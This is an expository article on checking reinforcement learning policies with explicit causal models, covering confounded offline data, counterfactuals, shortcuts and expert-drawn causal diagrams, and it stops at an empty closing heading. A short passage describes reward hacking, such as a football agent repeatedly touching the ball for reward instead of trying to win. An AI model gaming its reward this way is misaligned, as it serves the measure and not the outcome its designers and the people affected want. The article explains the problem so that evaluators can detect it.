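# Using explicit causal models to check reinforcement learning policies

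## Policies, causes and the difference between seeing and doing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Researchers have trained policies to play board games, control robots and recommend treatments for patients. They usually judge a policy by the reward it collects or seems likely to collect.

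A policy can score highly without working for the reason its designers think. The patients it would treat might have recovered anyway. The policy might rely on a sign that accompanies good outcomes in one hospital but not in the next, or the reward might be easy to raise without helping anyone. A causal model states which variables influence which. Given such a model, one can either calculate from the available data whether the policy causes the good outcomes or prove that those data are not enough to tell.

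### Policies and the data behind them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes the *state* of its environment, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The action partly determines the next state. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's blood pressure and test results, the action a dose, and the reward 1 if the patient leaves alive and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

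*Policy value* is the expected total reward if the policy actually took charge:

V(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E_π means the average over everything that could happen while π chooses the actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

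In *online learning*, the agent tries out its current policy, records what happens, improves the policy and tries again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is often too expensive or too dangerous, for example in healthcare and driving. In *offline learning*, the agent learns only from a fixed set of *logged data*, which records situations, actions and outcomes. Another decision-maker chose those actions by following a rule called the *behaviour policy*. That decision-maker may be a group of physicians, an older program or a mixture, and the learner often does not know what policy it followed.

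So an offline learner needs an average taken while π chooses the actions, but its data were collected while something else chose them. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) illustrate the danger with a standard example, in which visits to the doctor are correlated with illness but staying away from the doctor does not make anyone healthier. They argue that this danger arises mostly in offline learning, because an agent that learns from its own trials has access to whatever drove its actions.

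### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a mathematical description of how each variable in a situation gets its value. It has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model and which the learner usually cannot see;
- modelled variables, such as the treatment and the recovery;
- one function for each modelled variable, which produces its value from its direct causes and from background variables;
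- a probability distribution over the background variables, which supplies all the randomness.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the definition with a clinic for a chronic disease. Physicians there choose between two treatments, 0 and 1. The only background variable, U, is the patient's age, rescaled so that it falls evenly between 0 and 1. The modelled variables are the treatment X and the recovery Y, which is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Their functions contain a coefficient for how much worse treatment 1 is, and with that coefficient set to 0.1 they read:

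X ← 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, otherwise 0

The arrows run one way because treatment affects recovery, but changing a patient's recovery would not change the treatment they had. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.3. Treatment 0 is therefore at least as good for every patient, and better for some.

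The physician knows the patient's age, but the learner does not because privacy rules keep it out of the records. Age affects both the treatment and the recovery, so it is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

A *causal diagram* represents such a model without its equations. It has a point for each modelled variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's function. A double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a background factor. The clinic's diagram has an arrow from X to Y, and a double-headed arrow between them because both depend on the unrecorded age.

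The diagram specifies much less than the full model. Changing the minus sign in the recovery equation to a plus would make treatment 1 the better one without changing the diagram. A diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow only permits one. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sailors and scurvy, with arrows from eating fruit to vitamin C and from vitamin C to scurvy. The absence of a direct arrow from fruit to scurvy means that, in this model, fruit protects sailors only through vitamin C.

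An *intervention*, written do(x), sets a variable to x by replacing its function in the model with the constant x. The other functions and the distribution of the background variables stay the same. For the clinic, do(X = 1) means everyone gets treatment 1, whatever their age.

Deploying a policy is the same operation, except that the physician's function is replaced by the policy's function instead of a constant. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes the change as the loss of the arrow that runs from the hidden context to the action under the behaviour policy. The arrow disappears because the new policy uses only the recorded state. The new policy's value is therefore a property of the altered model, although the logged data come from the original one.

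### The clinic, step by step

Sorting the patients by age makes the whole example visible at once.

| U (rescaled age) | Share of patients | Physician gives | Recovers under treatment 0? | Recovers under treatment 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.3 | 30% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 1 | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 1 | no | no |
| 0.8 and above | 20% | 0 | no | no |

Start with the records. Everyone on treatment 0 has U of at least 0.8, and recovery on that treatment requires U below 0.4, so nobody recovers:

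P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = P(U < 0.4 | U ≥ 0.8) = 0

Those on treatment 1 make up 80% of patients. The ones who recover have U below 0.3, which is 30% of all patients:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(U < 0.3 | U < 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

In a file of 1,000 patients, that means 300 of the 800 on treatment 1 recover and none of the 200 on treatment 0 do. Anyone reading the file would choose treatment 1.

Now assign a treatment to everyone. Age no longer has any say in who gets what, so the condition after the vertical bar disappears:

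P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(U < 0.4) = 0.4

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(U < 0.3) = 0.3

Treatment 0 has more recoveries, 400 to 300. The worse treatment looks better in the records because the physician reserved the better one for patients whom neither treatment could help.

The same arithmetic gives the value of any policy available to a learner that cannot see age. A policy that gives treatment 1 with probability p has value 0.4 − 0.1p, which is highest at p = 0. An offline learner that used the recorded recovery rates as estimates of the treatments' effects would instead choose p = 1, always giving treatment 1. It would expect a recovery rate of 0.375, but the actual rate would be 0.3, the same as the physicians were already achieving.

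More records of the same kind would not help. Suppose that patients on treatment 0 recovered only when U was below 0.2. Nobody that young ever received treatment 0, so every entry in the file would stay the same, and yet treatment 1 would now be the better choice, at 0.3 against 0.2. The two clinics produce identical data and call for opposite policies, so the data cannot reveal which clinic one is in. (They can still limit how good or bad each treatment might be, and such limits are known as causal bounds.)

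Recording age would not be enough in this clinic either. The physician always follows the rule, so the data would still include no patient with U below 0.8 who received treatment 0.

The same problem arises in longer sequences of decisions. In another example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a manager decides each day whether to restock, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the decision and the day's profit. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 a day for every combination of stock level and decision, so the decision seems to make no difference. Yet a fixed rule based only on the stock level earns 0.82 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rule earns a long-run total of 8.2, compared with 1 for the manager. Reinforcement learning normally computes such totals recursively from the probabilities of moving between states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)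 points out that with hidden confounders, these must be the probabilities under intervention, not the ones in the records.

### Three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorted causal questions into three levels, which he associated with seeing, doing and imagining.

Questions about *seeing* concern associations in the data, such as "How often do patients on treatment 1 recover?" The answer is 0.375. Questions about *doing* concern what would happen under an intervention, such as "How many would recover if everyone got treatment 1?" The answer is 0.3. Questions about *imagining*, or counterfactuals, concern how something that has already happened would have turned out if circumstances had been different. For example, half of all the clinic's patients received treatment 1 and did not recover, and we can ask how many of them would have recovered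 on treatment 0. The table shows that one in five would have, because only those with U between 0.3 and 0.4, a tenth of all patients, recover on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1.

The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion here because it can refer to two kinds of question. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering counterfactual queries, by which they roughly mean "what would happen under a different policy?" That is a question about doing. Schulte and Poupart use the example of a hockey player to distinguish such questions from what they call hindsight questions. "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" is about a different action. "I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot?" is a hindsight question because it also includes the known outcome. Hindsight questions need a causal model even when the agent has learned online.

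An experiment can answer a question about doing, at least on average, but generally not one about imagining what would have happened otherwise. The short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that this is because nobody can go back to people who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a second medical example, in which all three levels give different answers. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, but this is not recorded. Most resistant patients, and no others, have high blood pressure, which is recorded. Physicians usually prescribe a drug for high blood pressure. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and none of the other patients who take it do. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others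 survive.

In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, but the drug lowers survival overall. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and 40% would if no one did. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and it would have killed roughly nine in ten of the untreated survivors.

Unlike the physicians in the clinic, these physicians were not doing harm. Under the model's equations, overall survival in their care is about 44%, higher than if they had treated everyone or no one, because they mostly gave the drug to the people it helps. A gap between seeing and doing comes from how the data arose and is not by itself evidence that the behaviour policy was bad.

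This second case is also easier to analyze. The resistance influences the prescription only through blood pressure, which is in the records, and the physicians depart from their usual practice for one patient in ten. An analyst can therefore compare treated with untreated patients separately among those with and without high blood pressure, then average the results, weighted by the size of each group. This recovers exactly 25% and 40%. A quantity is *identifiable* when it can be computed from the available data and the assumptions in the diagram. The effect of treatment is identifiable in this case but not in the clinic.

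The clinic example is typical. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee show that for any standard reinforcement learning environment in which hidden confounders are allowed, there is another with the same diagram and the same records that responds differently to the agent's actions. Determining how the environment responds therefore requires either an experiment or an assumption about causes. The assumption may be wrong, but writing it down as a missing arrow in the diagram lets a physician or an engineer object to it.

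### What "targeting true causes" could mean

The statement that a policy "targets true causes" combines three claims, and one can be true of a policy while another is false.

**The policy's actions produce the value credited to it.** This claim is about the link from action to outcome. It fails in the clinic, where "always give treatment 1" is credited with recoveries that happened because the patients were young. Testing the claim requires working out the policy's value under intervention, either by running an experiment or by combining logged data with a defensible causal diagram.

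**The features it responds to will keep their meaning when conditions change.** In the drug example, a policy that treats exactly the patients with high blood pressure has a value of about 47%, which is higher than the physicians'. The first claim therefore holds, and we can establish this without an experiment because blood pressure is in the records. But blood pressure has no influence on survival in this model, and is useful only because it indicates which patients are resistant.

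If a change of diet gave everyone high blood pressure, the same policy would treat everyone, and survival would drop to 25%. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right action or the reward in training but stops doing so when conditions change. When a policy relies on a shortcut instead of the cause it should respond to, this is called *causal confusion*.

Requiring a policy to respond only to causes of the outcome would be too strict, though, since physicians rightly rely on symptoms all the time. But the connection between the symptom and the underlying condition has to last, and the policy's value in the old conditions doesn't show whether it will.

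Deng and colleagues report that standard methods easily overfit to the one environment they train in and then fail after minor changes. They cite a 2017 multi-agent case in which a well-trained agent struggled once its opponent slightly altered its strategy. To test for this problem, an evaluator can change the conditions, or the features one at a time, and watch what the policy does.

**The reward is produced by the outcome people want.** So far we have assumed that Y is recovery. A real clinic might instead use "did not come back within 30days", which is easier to record. Recovered patients do not come back, but neither do patients who have died or given up on the clinic. A policy could therefore truly cause fewer return visits, through features whose meaning never changes, and still be a bad policy. Murphy's example of this problem, known as reward hacking, is a football-playing agent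 that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Estimating the policy's effect on the reward more accurately does not prevent this problem, because the football player really does affect its reward. Detecting the problem requires examining what produces the reward and checking whether anything other than the wanted outcome can raise it.

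Each claim therefore needs its own test. An experiment that measures return visits perfectly can confirm the credited value without testing the other two claims. Showing that a policy ignores irrelevant features does not establish that its actions help. A learner can also misread the records even when its reward is well chosen, as in the clinic example, where the reward is the patient's recovery.

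## Deciding whether an explicit causal model is needed

Drawing a causal diagram takes time and expert knowledge, and for many reinforcement learning systems it would not change the estimate of the policy's value. Whether it is worth doing depends mainly on who chose the actions in the data and what the evaluator wants to know.

### When recorded frequencies are already causal

Schulte and Poupart argue that online learners can do without a causal diagram. They start from the fact that a reward comes after the action, so it cannot have caused the action. If the two are correlated for any reason other than the action's effect on the reward, some earlier factor must have influenced both.

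Now suppose that the learner's observations include every direct cause of the action. Any common cause then has to work through something the learner has recorded. Comparing only situations in which those recorded causes had the same values removes its influence. In symbols, if the observations o include all the direct causes of the action A, then for any later outcome Y

P(Y | o, do(A = a)) = P(Y | o, A = a)

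The right-hand side is an ordinary frequency, which the agent can count.

An online agent meets this condition almost by construction, because a program chooses its actions from the agent's own observations. The condition still holds when the agent explores. A common scheme picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise follows the current policy. The random draw affects only the action, so it is not a confounder. The condition also holds if the agent stores its experience and learns from it after its policy has changed, since the old and new policies use the same observations.

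Offline data break the condition when the behaviour policy observed something the learner does not. Schulte and Poupart's example is a hockey player who is healthy half the time and close to the goal half the time, and who shoots only when both are true. The shot goes in if the goalkeeper is unfit, which is also the case half the time. An unhealthy player never scores.

The player knows their own health. When they are healthy and close to the goal, a shot scores with probability 1/2, whether they chose to shoot or were told to. A coach working from match data sees positions but not health. Shots from close range also score half the time in this data. But if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only 1/4 of the shots will score, because half of the players now shooting are unhealthy.

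Schulte and Poupart's cases come down to whether the learner can see what drove the recorded actions:

| Setting | Example | Does the learner see what drove the actions? | Do recorded frequencies give the actions' effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online learning | A program learns a video game by playing it | Yes, it chose the actions | Yes |
| Offline, but the policy under evaluation also produced the data | A team measures how well its current policy is doing | Yes, the observations are the same | Yes |
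| Offline, with everything visible to both sides | A Go program learns from the games of Go masters | Yes, the whole board is visible | Yes |
| Offline, with a new policy and some of the behaviour policy's inputs missing | A driving program learns from drone footage that does not show tail lights | No | Not in general |

The drone footage doesn't show the tail light of the car in front, which is part of why drivers brake and also a sign of danger ahead. Medical records usually have the same defect, since physicians notice things at the bedside that nobody records. The logs of an older automated system can have it too, if that system used an input that the new one lacks or if staff sometimes overrode it. The practical test is to try to list everything that influenced the recorded actions and check that all of it is in the data.

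One objection is that an agent may not know the causes of its own choices. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. His urge to make a risky bet is itself a reason to reconsider. They reply that this can happen to people but is unlikely with a computer program, because its interface defines what can influence its output. That seems right for a program acting alone, but less so for one whose operators intervene when nobody records the timing.

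The argument is also limited to the effects of actions in the environment where the agent learned. An online agent can still rely on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

Causal models have other uses online, but these mostly speed up learning. For example, a diagram can show that a driving agent doesn't need to consider its own brake light when deciding whether to brake. Schulte and Poupart also cite experiments in which agents learned faster from extra experience that a causal model generated.

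### Questions about a known outcome

Whether an explicit causal model is needed depends on the kind of question as well as the source of the data. When the learner can see what drove the actions, it can use ordinary frequencies to answer *what-if* questions, which ignore the actual result, but not hindsight questions, which take that result into account.

Suppose the hockey player is healthy and close to the goal but passes, and the team scores a moment later. Without knowing the result, the player can estimate from earlier shots that a shot would have scored with probability 1/2. But the goal shows that the goalkeeper is unfit, and in this model fitness does not change during play. In hindsight, the probability that a shot would have scored is therefore 1.

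To get from 1/2 to 1, the evaluator uses what happened to update the probabilities of the hidden factors, replaces the action, and then calculates the new result from the model's equations. A table of shot success rates does not contain enough information for this, however much experience went into it.

The coach needs the model even to answer a what-if question. If a player close to the goal did not shoot, the player must have been unhealthy, so a shot would have scored with probability 0. The probability of scoring from close range is therefore 1/2 for shots that players chose to take, 1/4 for shots that the coach ordered, and 0 for shots that players declined.

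Accident investigations often raise hindsight questions, such as Bareinboim and colleagues' example of whether braking hard prevented a collision. A company would need a causal model to answer that question even if it had trained its driving agent entirely online. Researchers would also need one to replay a sepsis patient's recorded stay under a different policy.

### A store whose records hide the best rule

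In the inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the manager's records make restocking seem to have no effect on profit. The records are misleading even though they pass a standard check, and the store's equations show why.

Let S be 1 if the store is full and 0 if it is empty, X be 1 if the manager orders goods, and Y be 1 if the day is profitable. There are three hidden disturbances: an operating error E, which occurs on 90% of days, and unusual demand D and a price swing M, which each occur on 10%. The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", so adding "⊕ E" to an expression reverses its value on days with an error. The equations are:

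X ← S ⊕ E

Y ← S ⊕ X ⊕ E ⊕ M

next day's S ← (S or X) ⊕ E ⊕ D

On a day without disturbances, the store makes a profit if the manager orders when it is empty or does not order when it is full. An error reverses the result, and so does a price swing.

The first equation implies that S ⊕ X always equals E in the manager's records. Substituting this into the second gives Y = E ⊕ E ⊕ M = M. Recorded profit therefore depends only on price swings and averages 0.1 a day for all four combinations of stock and decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

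Bareinboim and colleagues print 9 for each of the four long-run values that a learner would compute from these records, but their equations give 1. They also report that the learner would choose to order when the store is empty. Since all four values are equal, this choice is an arbitrary tie-break.

Suppose a program now takes over the ordering, so that errors no longer influence the decision. If the program orders when the store is full and not when it is empty, S ⊕ X is always 0 and Y = E ⊕ M. The day is profitable if there is an error or a price swing but not both, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The opposite rule is profitable on the remaining days.

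| Who or what decides | Average daily profit | Discounted total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager | 0.1 | 1 |
| Program: order when full, not when empty | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| Program: order when empty, not when full | 0.18 | 1.8 |

Ordering for a full store is an odd rule. It performs best only because an error reverses the effect of the decision on nine days out of ten, so the choice that would be wrong on a normal day is usually the better one.

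The manager does worse than either fixed rule because the error also affects the manager's decision. On days with an error, the manager orders if the store is empty, which would have been right without the error, and on other days the manager orders if the store is full, which is wrong. The manager's decision turns out well only when the price swings.

An engineer might test these records for the *Markov property*, which holds when the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Reinforcement learning methods commonly assume this property, and a failed test can reveal that the state leaves out something important. The store's records pass the test, and so would data collected while the program was in charge, even though the probabilities differ. For example, an empty store that orders nothing has a 0.1 chance of being full the next day in the manager's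 records, but a 0.82 chance under intervention.

More data would not help either, because two environments can have the same causal diagram and produce the same records but respond differently to intervention (Bareinboim and colleagues' Proposition 1).

Changing only the store's profit equation can change how ordering rules rank. If profit is Y ← M, the records stay the same, but every ordering rule earns the same profit. If profit instead equals M when S ⊕ X = E and 0 otherwise, the records are again the same, because the manager's decisions always satisfy that condition. But ordering when full then earns 0.01 a day and ordering when empty earns 0.09, which reverses their original ranking.

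An experiment would quickly distinguish these stores. If each store ordered only when full for a week, the original would have about six profitable days, and the one with the reversed ranking would probably have none. When a trial is this cheap and harmless, running it is a better use of time than drawing a diagram. The case for an explicit model is strongest when trials are slow or dangerous and the records omit something the decision-makers knew.

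### Agents that already contain a model

Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned how its environment works, and two theorems support this claim. If the claim is true, people may not need to write the model down.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a single decision. Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it by a constant, flipping it, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent is told what changed and must decide well without further training. The paper proves that if the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, those decisions alone determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence the agent's score, including variables it never observes.

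The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent wins a bet if it correctly guesses whether Y will be 1 or 0. With probability q, someone sets X to 1, and otherwise they set Y to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and an optimal agent bets on 1 once this exceeds one half.

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the unknown probability must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If it switches at about q = 0.83 when the game instead sets X to 0, the corresponding probability is 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so we can infer from the agent's bets alone that X influences Y.

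Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow for some *regret*, the shortfall in expected score compared with the best policy. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered diagram may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after such changes.

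These assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and the theorem excludes some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable alters the spread of the scores but not their average. More importantly for reinforcement learning, the decision must not influence the score by changing the environment. This excludes ordinary sequential problems such as the store, where today's order affects tomorrow's stock, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

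*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does treat sequential decisions, but under different assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. It must achieve many different goals in this one environment, rather than adapt to new environments. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

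The method for recovering the model offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. Its choices indicate which goal is more likely to succeed, and these comparisons yield an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent achieves goals of up to 51 steps as reliably as possible (δ = 0), the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 is within 0.1 of the true value. If the agent is only half as reliable as the best possible one, the estimate is still within about 0.14. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it achieves a fixed fraction of the best success rate on long enough tasks.

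The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With the same 51-step agent, the error for a transition with probability 0.01 can be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about a rare side effect.

Short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their first action, are also an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind may give no information about the size of the transition probabilities. They construct a policy that is optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability. Perfect performance on one-step goals is therefore not evidence of an underlying model.

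In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated experience and then recovered models from their policies. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered models still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was random, small and fully visible, unlike a hospital.

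### What an implicit model offers an evaluator

Both papers present these hidden models as useful for safety. Richens and Everitt argue that one can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. Richens and colleagues point out that their method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when the developer keeps the network's internals private.

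However, the guarantees apply to agents already known to perform well across a very wide range of changes or goals, and an evaluator is still trying to find out whether the policy performs well. Without that knowledge, the extraction method still produces a model, but its accuracy is unknown.

The store manager's records fit several possible stores with different best rules, so training a policy on them cannot reveal which store is the real one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that, in general, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If the policy's choices reflect the assumption that ordering makes no difference, a model extracted from those choices will contain the same assumption. Comparing the policy with that model would show that the policy is consistent, and the evaluator could easily mistake this for evidence that it is correct.

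The theorems also leave questions open even when their assumptions hold. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. That model predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it generally does not show which of two variables influences the other when both change at the same time. The model in Richens and Everitt's theorem does show the direction of influence, but it only predicts the effects of interventions. An accident investigator asking whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident would need further assumptions about the hidden factors.

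An extracted model is more useful when compared with independent knowledge. Suppose a policy's choices imply that a drug affects blood pressure, but the physicians' causal diagram has no arrow between the two. Either the agent has learned a false connection or the physicians have missed a real one, and the evaluator now knows which experiment to run. This comparison requires a diagram drawn without relying on the policy.

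## Drawing the causal diagram and testing it against data

People who know a setting well can draw its causal diagram without looking at the policy. They state the decision problem, list the variables, and decide which could influence which. They can then test some, but not all, of their assumptions against recorded data.

### Stating the decision problem

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a decision problem in three parts. The *environment* is a structural causal model of the setting. The *policy space* lists the actions the agent controls and what it sees before each one. The *reward* is a number calculated from variables in the environment.

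One of their examples is a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence. It has five recorded variables, in this order:

- S₁, the patient's condition at the start;
- X₁, the first treatment, which is 0 for behavioural therapy and 1 for medication;
- S₂, whether the patient responds, judged by how much they drink over the next two months;
- X₂, the second treatment, which is 0 for continuing as before and 1 for a more intensive plan that combines therapy and medication;
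- Y, the number of days without alcohol over 12 months.

The agent controls X₁ and X₂, and Y is the reward. Before choosing X₂, the agent might see the whole history (S₁, X₁ and S₂) or only the current state, S₂. It can never see anything that its next action will influence.

The best policy depends on whether the designers let the agent see the history or only S₂. In a simplified version, S₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is good (Y = 1) if exactly one of S₁ and X₂ is 1. Patients with S₁ = 0 therefore need the intensive plan (X₂ = 1), and the others should continue as before (X₂ = 0). An agent that sees the history can choose the right plan for every patient, so its best policy has a value of 1. An agent that sees only S₂ has to guess, so none of its policies has a value above 0.5.

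The 0.5 depends on S₂ carrying no information about S₁. If the two matched in 90% of patients, the agent could use S₂ in place of S₁ and reach 0.9. The result also depends on the reward. If the reward were −Y, the best policy would become the worst.

### Listing the variables and drawing the arrows

The list of variables must include whatever the behaviour policy saw that the learner does not see. Physicians treating alcohol dependence may notice how motivated a patient is without writing it down. Bareinboim and colleagues' equations include an unrecorded factor, U, which we can think of as motivation. U affects abstinence, and two coefficients set how strongly it also affects the physicians' two choices.

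The analyst then draws an arrow wherever one variable might directly influence another, and a two-headed arrow wherever two variables might share an unrecorded cause. Time order helps a lot, because it leaves only one possible direction for each of the ten pairs in the example.

In the version where physicians ignore motivation, S₁ has arrows to X₁ and S₂, X₁ has an arrow to S₂, and S₂ has an arrow to X₂. All four have arrows to Y. Since the assumptions are in the missing arrows, each missing arrow needs a reason that someone could challenge:

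| Missing arrow | What its absence rules out | Possible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ → X₂ | Physicians look back at the initial condition when they choose the second treatment | The clinic's protocol uses only the patient's response |
| X₁ → X₂ | The first treatment directly affects the choice of the second | The same protocol |
| X₁ ↔ Y and X₂ ↔ Y | Something unrecorded affects both a treatment choice and abstinence | Physicians follow the protocol whatever their impression of the patient |
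| S₂ ↔ Y | Something unrecorded affects both early drinking and later abstinence | Hard to defend if U is motivation |

The last row is a weakness in the example. The equations let U affect abstinence over the year but not drinking in the first two months, although motivation would probably affect both.

Problems that cover a longer period usually contain feedback. Drinking affects treatment, which affects drinking, but a causal diagram cannot contain a loop. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the standard solution, which is to give each variable a separate point for each time. Drinking in January then has an arrow to treatment in February, which has an arrow to drinking in March. Leaving out an arrow from January directly to March also needs a reason. A drug that stays in the body for two months would be a reason to add one.

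### Asking experts

An analyst usually has to get the arrows from people who know the setting. Five variables make 10 pairs, but 20 make 190, and few clinicians will answer 190 questions. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) therefore proposes asking only about the most informative arrows. *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* made each question easier by putting the variables in causal order and asking a community advisory group which earlier variables affected each later one.

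Many teams start with a draft diagram. *Central venous catheter infections* drew one from published work, revised it in 45-minute interviews with clinicians and then took it to a workshop. A workshop can hide disagreement if everyone sees the same draft. *Building causal models in pain research* instead made separate diagrams from the literature, from researchers and from people with chronic pain, and combined them only at the end.

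Most of the evidence on how far experts agree is indirect. The clinicians who helped with *Urinary tract infections in children* found many of the relationships uncontroversial, because the events were often visible and had a clear order. Hidden factors such as motivation probably cause more disagreement. *Let's DAG in* describes a project in which 174 research teams analyzed the same two datasets and got widely varying results, some in opposite directions, partly because they included different variables.

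People may turn the same statements into different causal diagrams. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that two coders working from the same statements produced identical diagrams only 51% of the time. The coders were interpreting other people's statements, so this figure doesn't measure disagreement among experts, but it is a good reason to show experts the finished diagram and ask whether it is what they meant.

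Experts can also agree and be wrong. Many of the clinicians who contributed to *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* had little experience treating the disease, because Australia had few cases at the time.

Researchers often publish causal diagrams without the reasons a critic would need to assess them. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 diagrams from four major journals. Fifty had no stated evidence for their arrows, and only 11 were reported to have involved experts. In 39 cases, the analysis controlled for different variables from those the diagram called for.

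### Finding consequences that data can refute

A diagram with missing arrows usually implies that some variables are independent of each other once others are known. *D-separation* is the rule for finding these independences. It looks at every *path* between two variables, meaning any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Each variable in the middle of a path forms one of three patterns:

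| Pattern | Example | Does it carry an association? | And among patients with the same middle value? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | X₁ → S₂ → X₂ | Yes | No |
| Fork | X₁ ← S₁ → Y | Yes | No |
| Collider | S₁ → X₁ ← U | No | Yes |

A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and comparing cases that share the same value of it can create an association between those causes. Suppose half of patients have a severe condition, half of each severity group are unmotivated, and physicians prescribe medication to anyone who is severely ill, unmotivated or both. Among all patients, severity and motivation are unrelated. Among those on medication, however, every mildly ill patient is unmotivated, compared with only half of the severely ill.

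A set of known variables *blocks* a path in either of two cases:

- the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it influences is in the set.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it d-separates them, and the two variables are independent given that set in any data generated according to the diagram. If a path remains open, the two variables can be dependent, but don't have to be.

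In the alcohol example, suppose again that physicians ignore motivation. Every path from X₁ to X₂ either passes through S₂ as a chain or has a collider at Y. Conditioning on S₂ therefore d-separates the two treatments. If 60% of the non-responders who started with therapy moved to the intensive plan, about 60% of those who started with medication should have moved to it too.

If the second figure is actually 30% in a large dataset, the diagram is wrong. One obvious repair is to add an arrow from X₁ to X₂, since physicians may have considered the first treatment when choosing the second. The other is to show motivation influencing both choices, as it may have done.

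The initial condition, S₁, can help to decide between these explanations. If the only mistake was the missing arrow from X₁ to X₂, S₁ should not help to predict X₂ among patients with the same X₁ and S₂. If motivation influenced both choices, X₁ is a collider between S₁ and motivation, so S₁ generally will help. But S₁ would also help if physicians had looked it up when choosing X₂, and we cannot use these records to distinguish that harmless explanation from the harmful one, motivation.

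Adding arrows to a diagram makes it safer to assume but harder to test. Once the diagram lets motivation affect both treatments and abstinence, it implies no independences among the five recorded variables, so no independence test could refute it.

### Testing on real data

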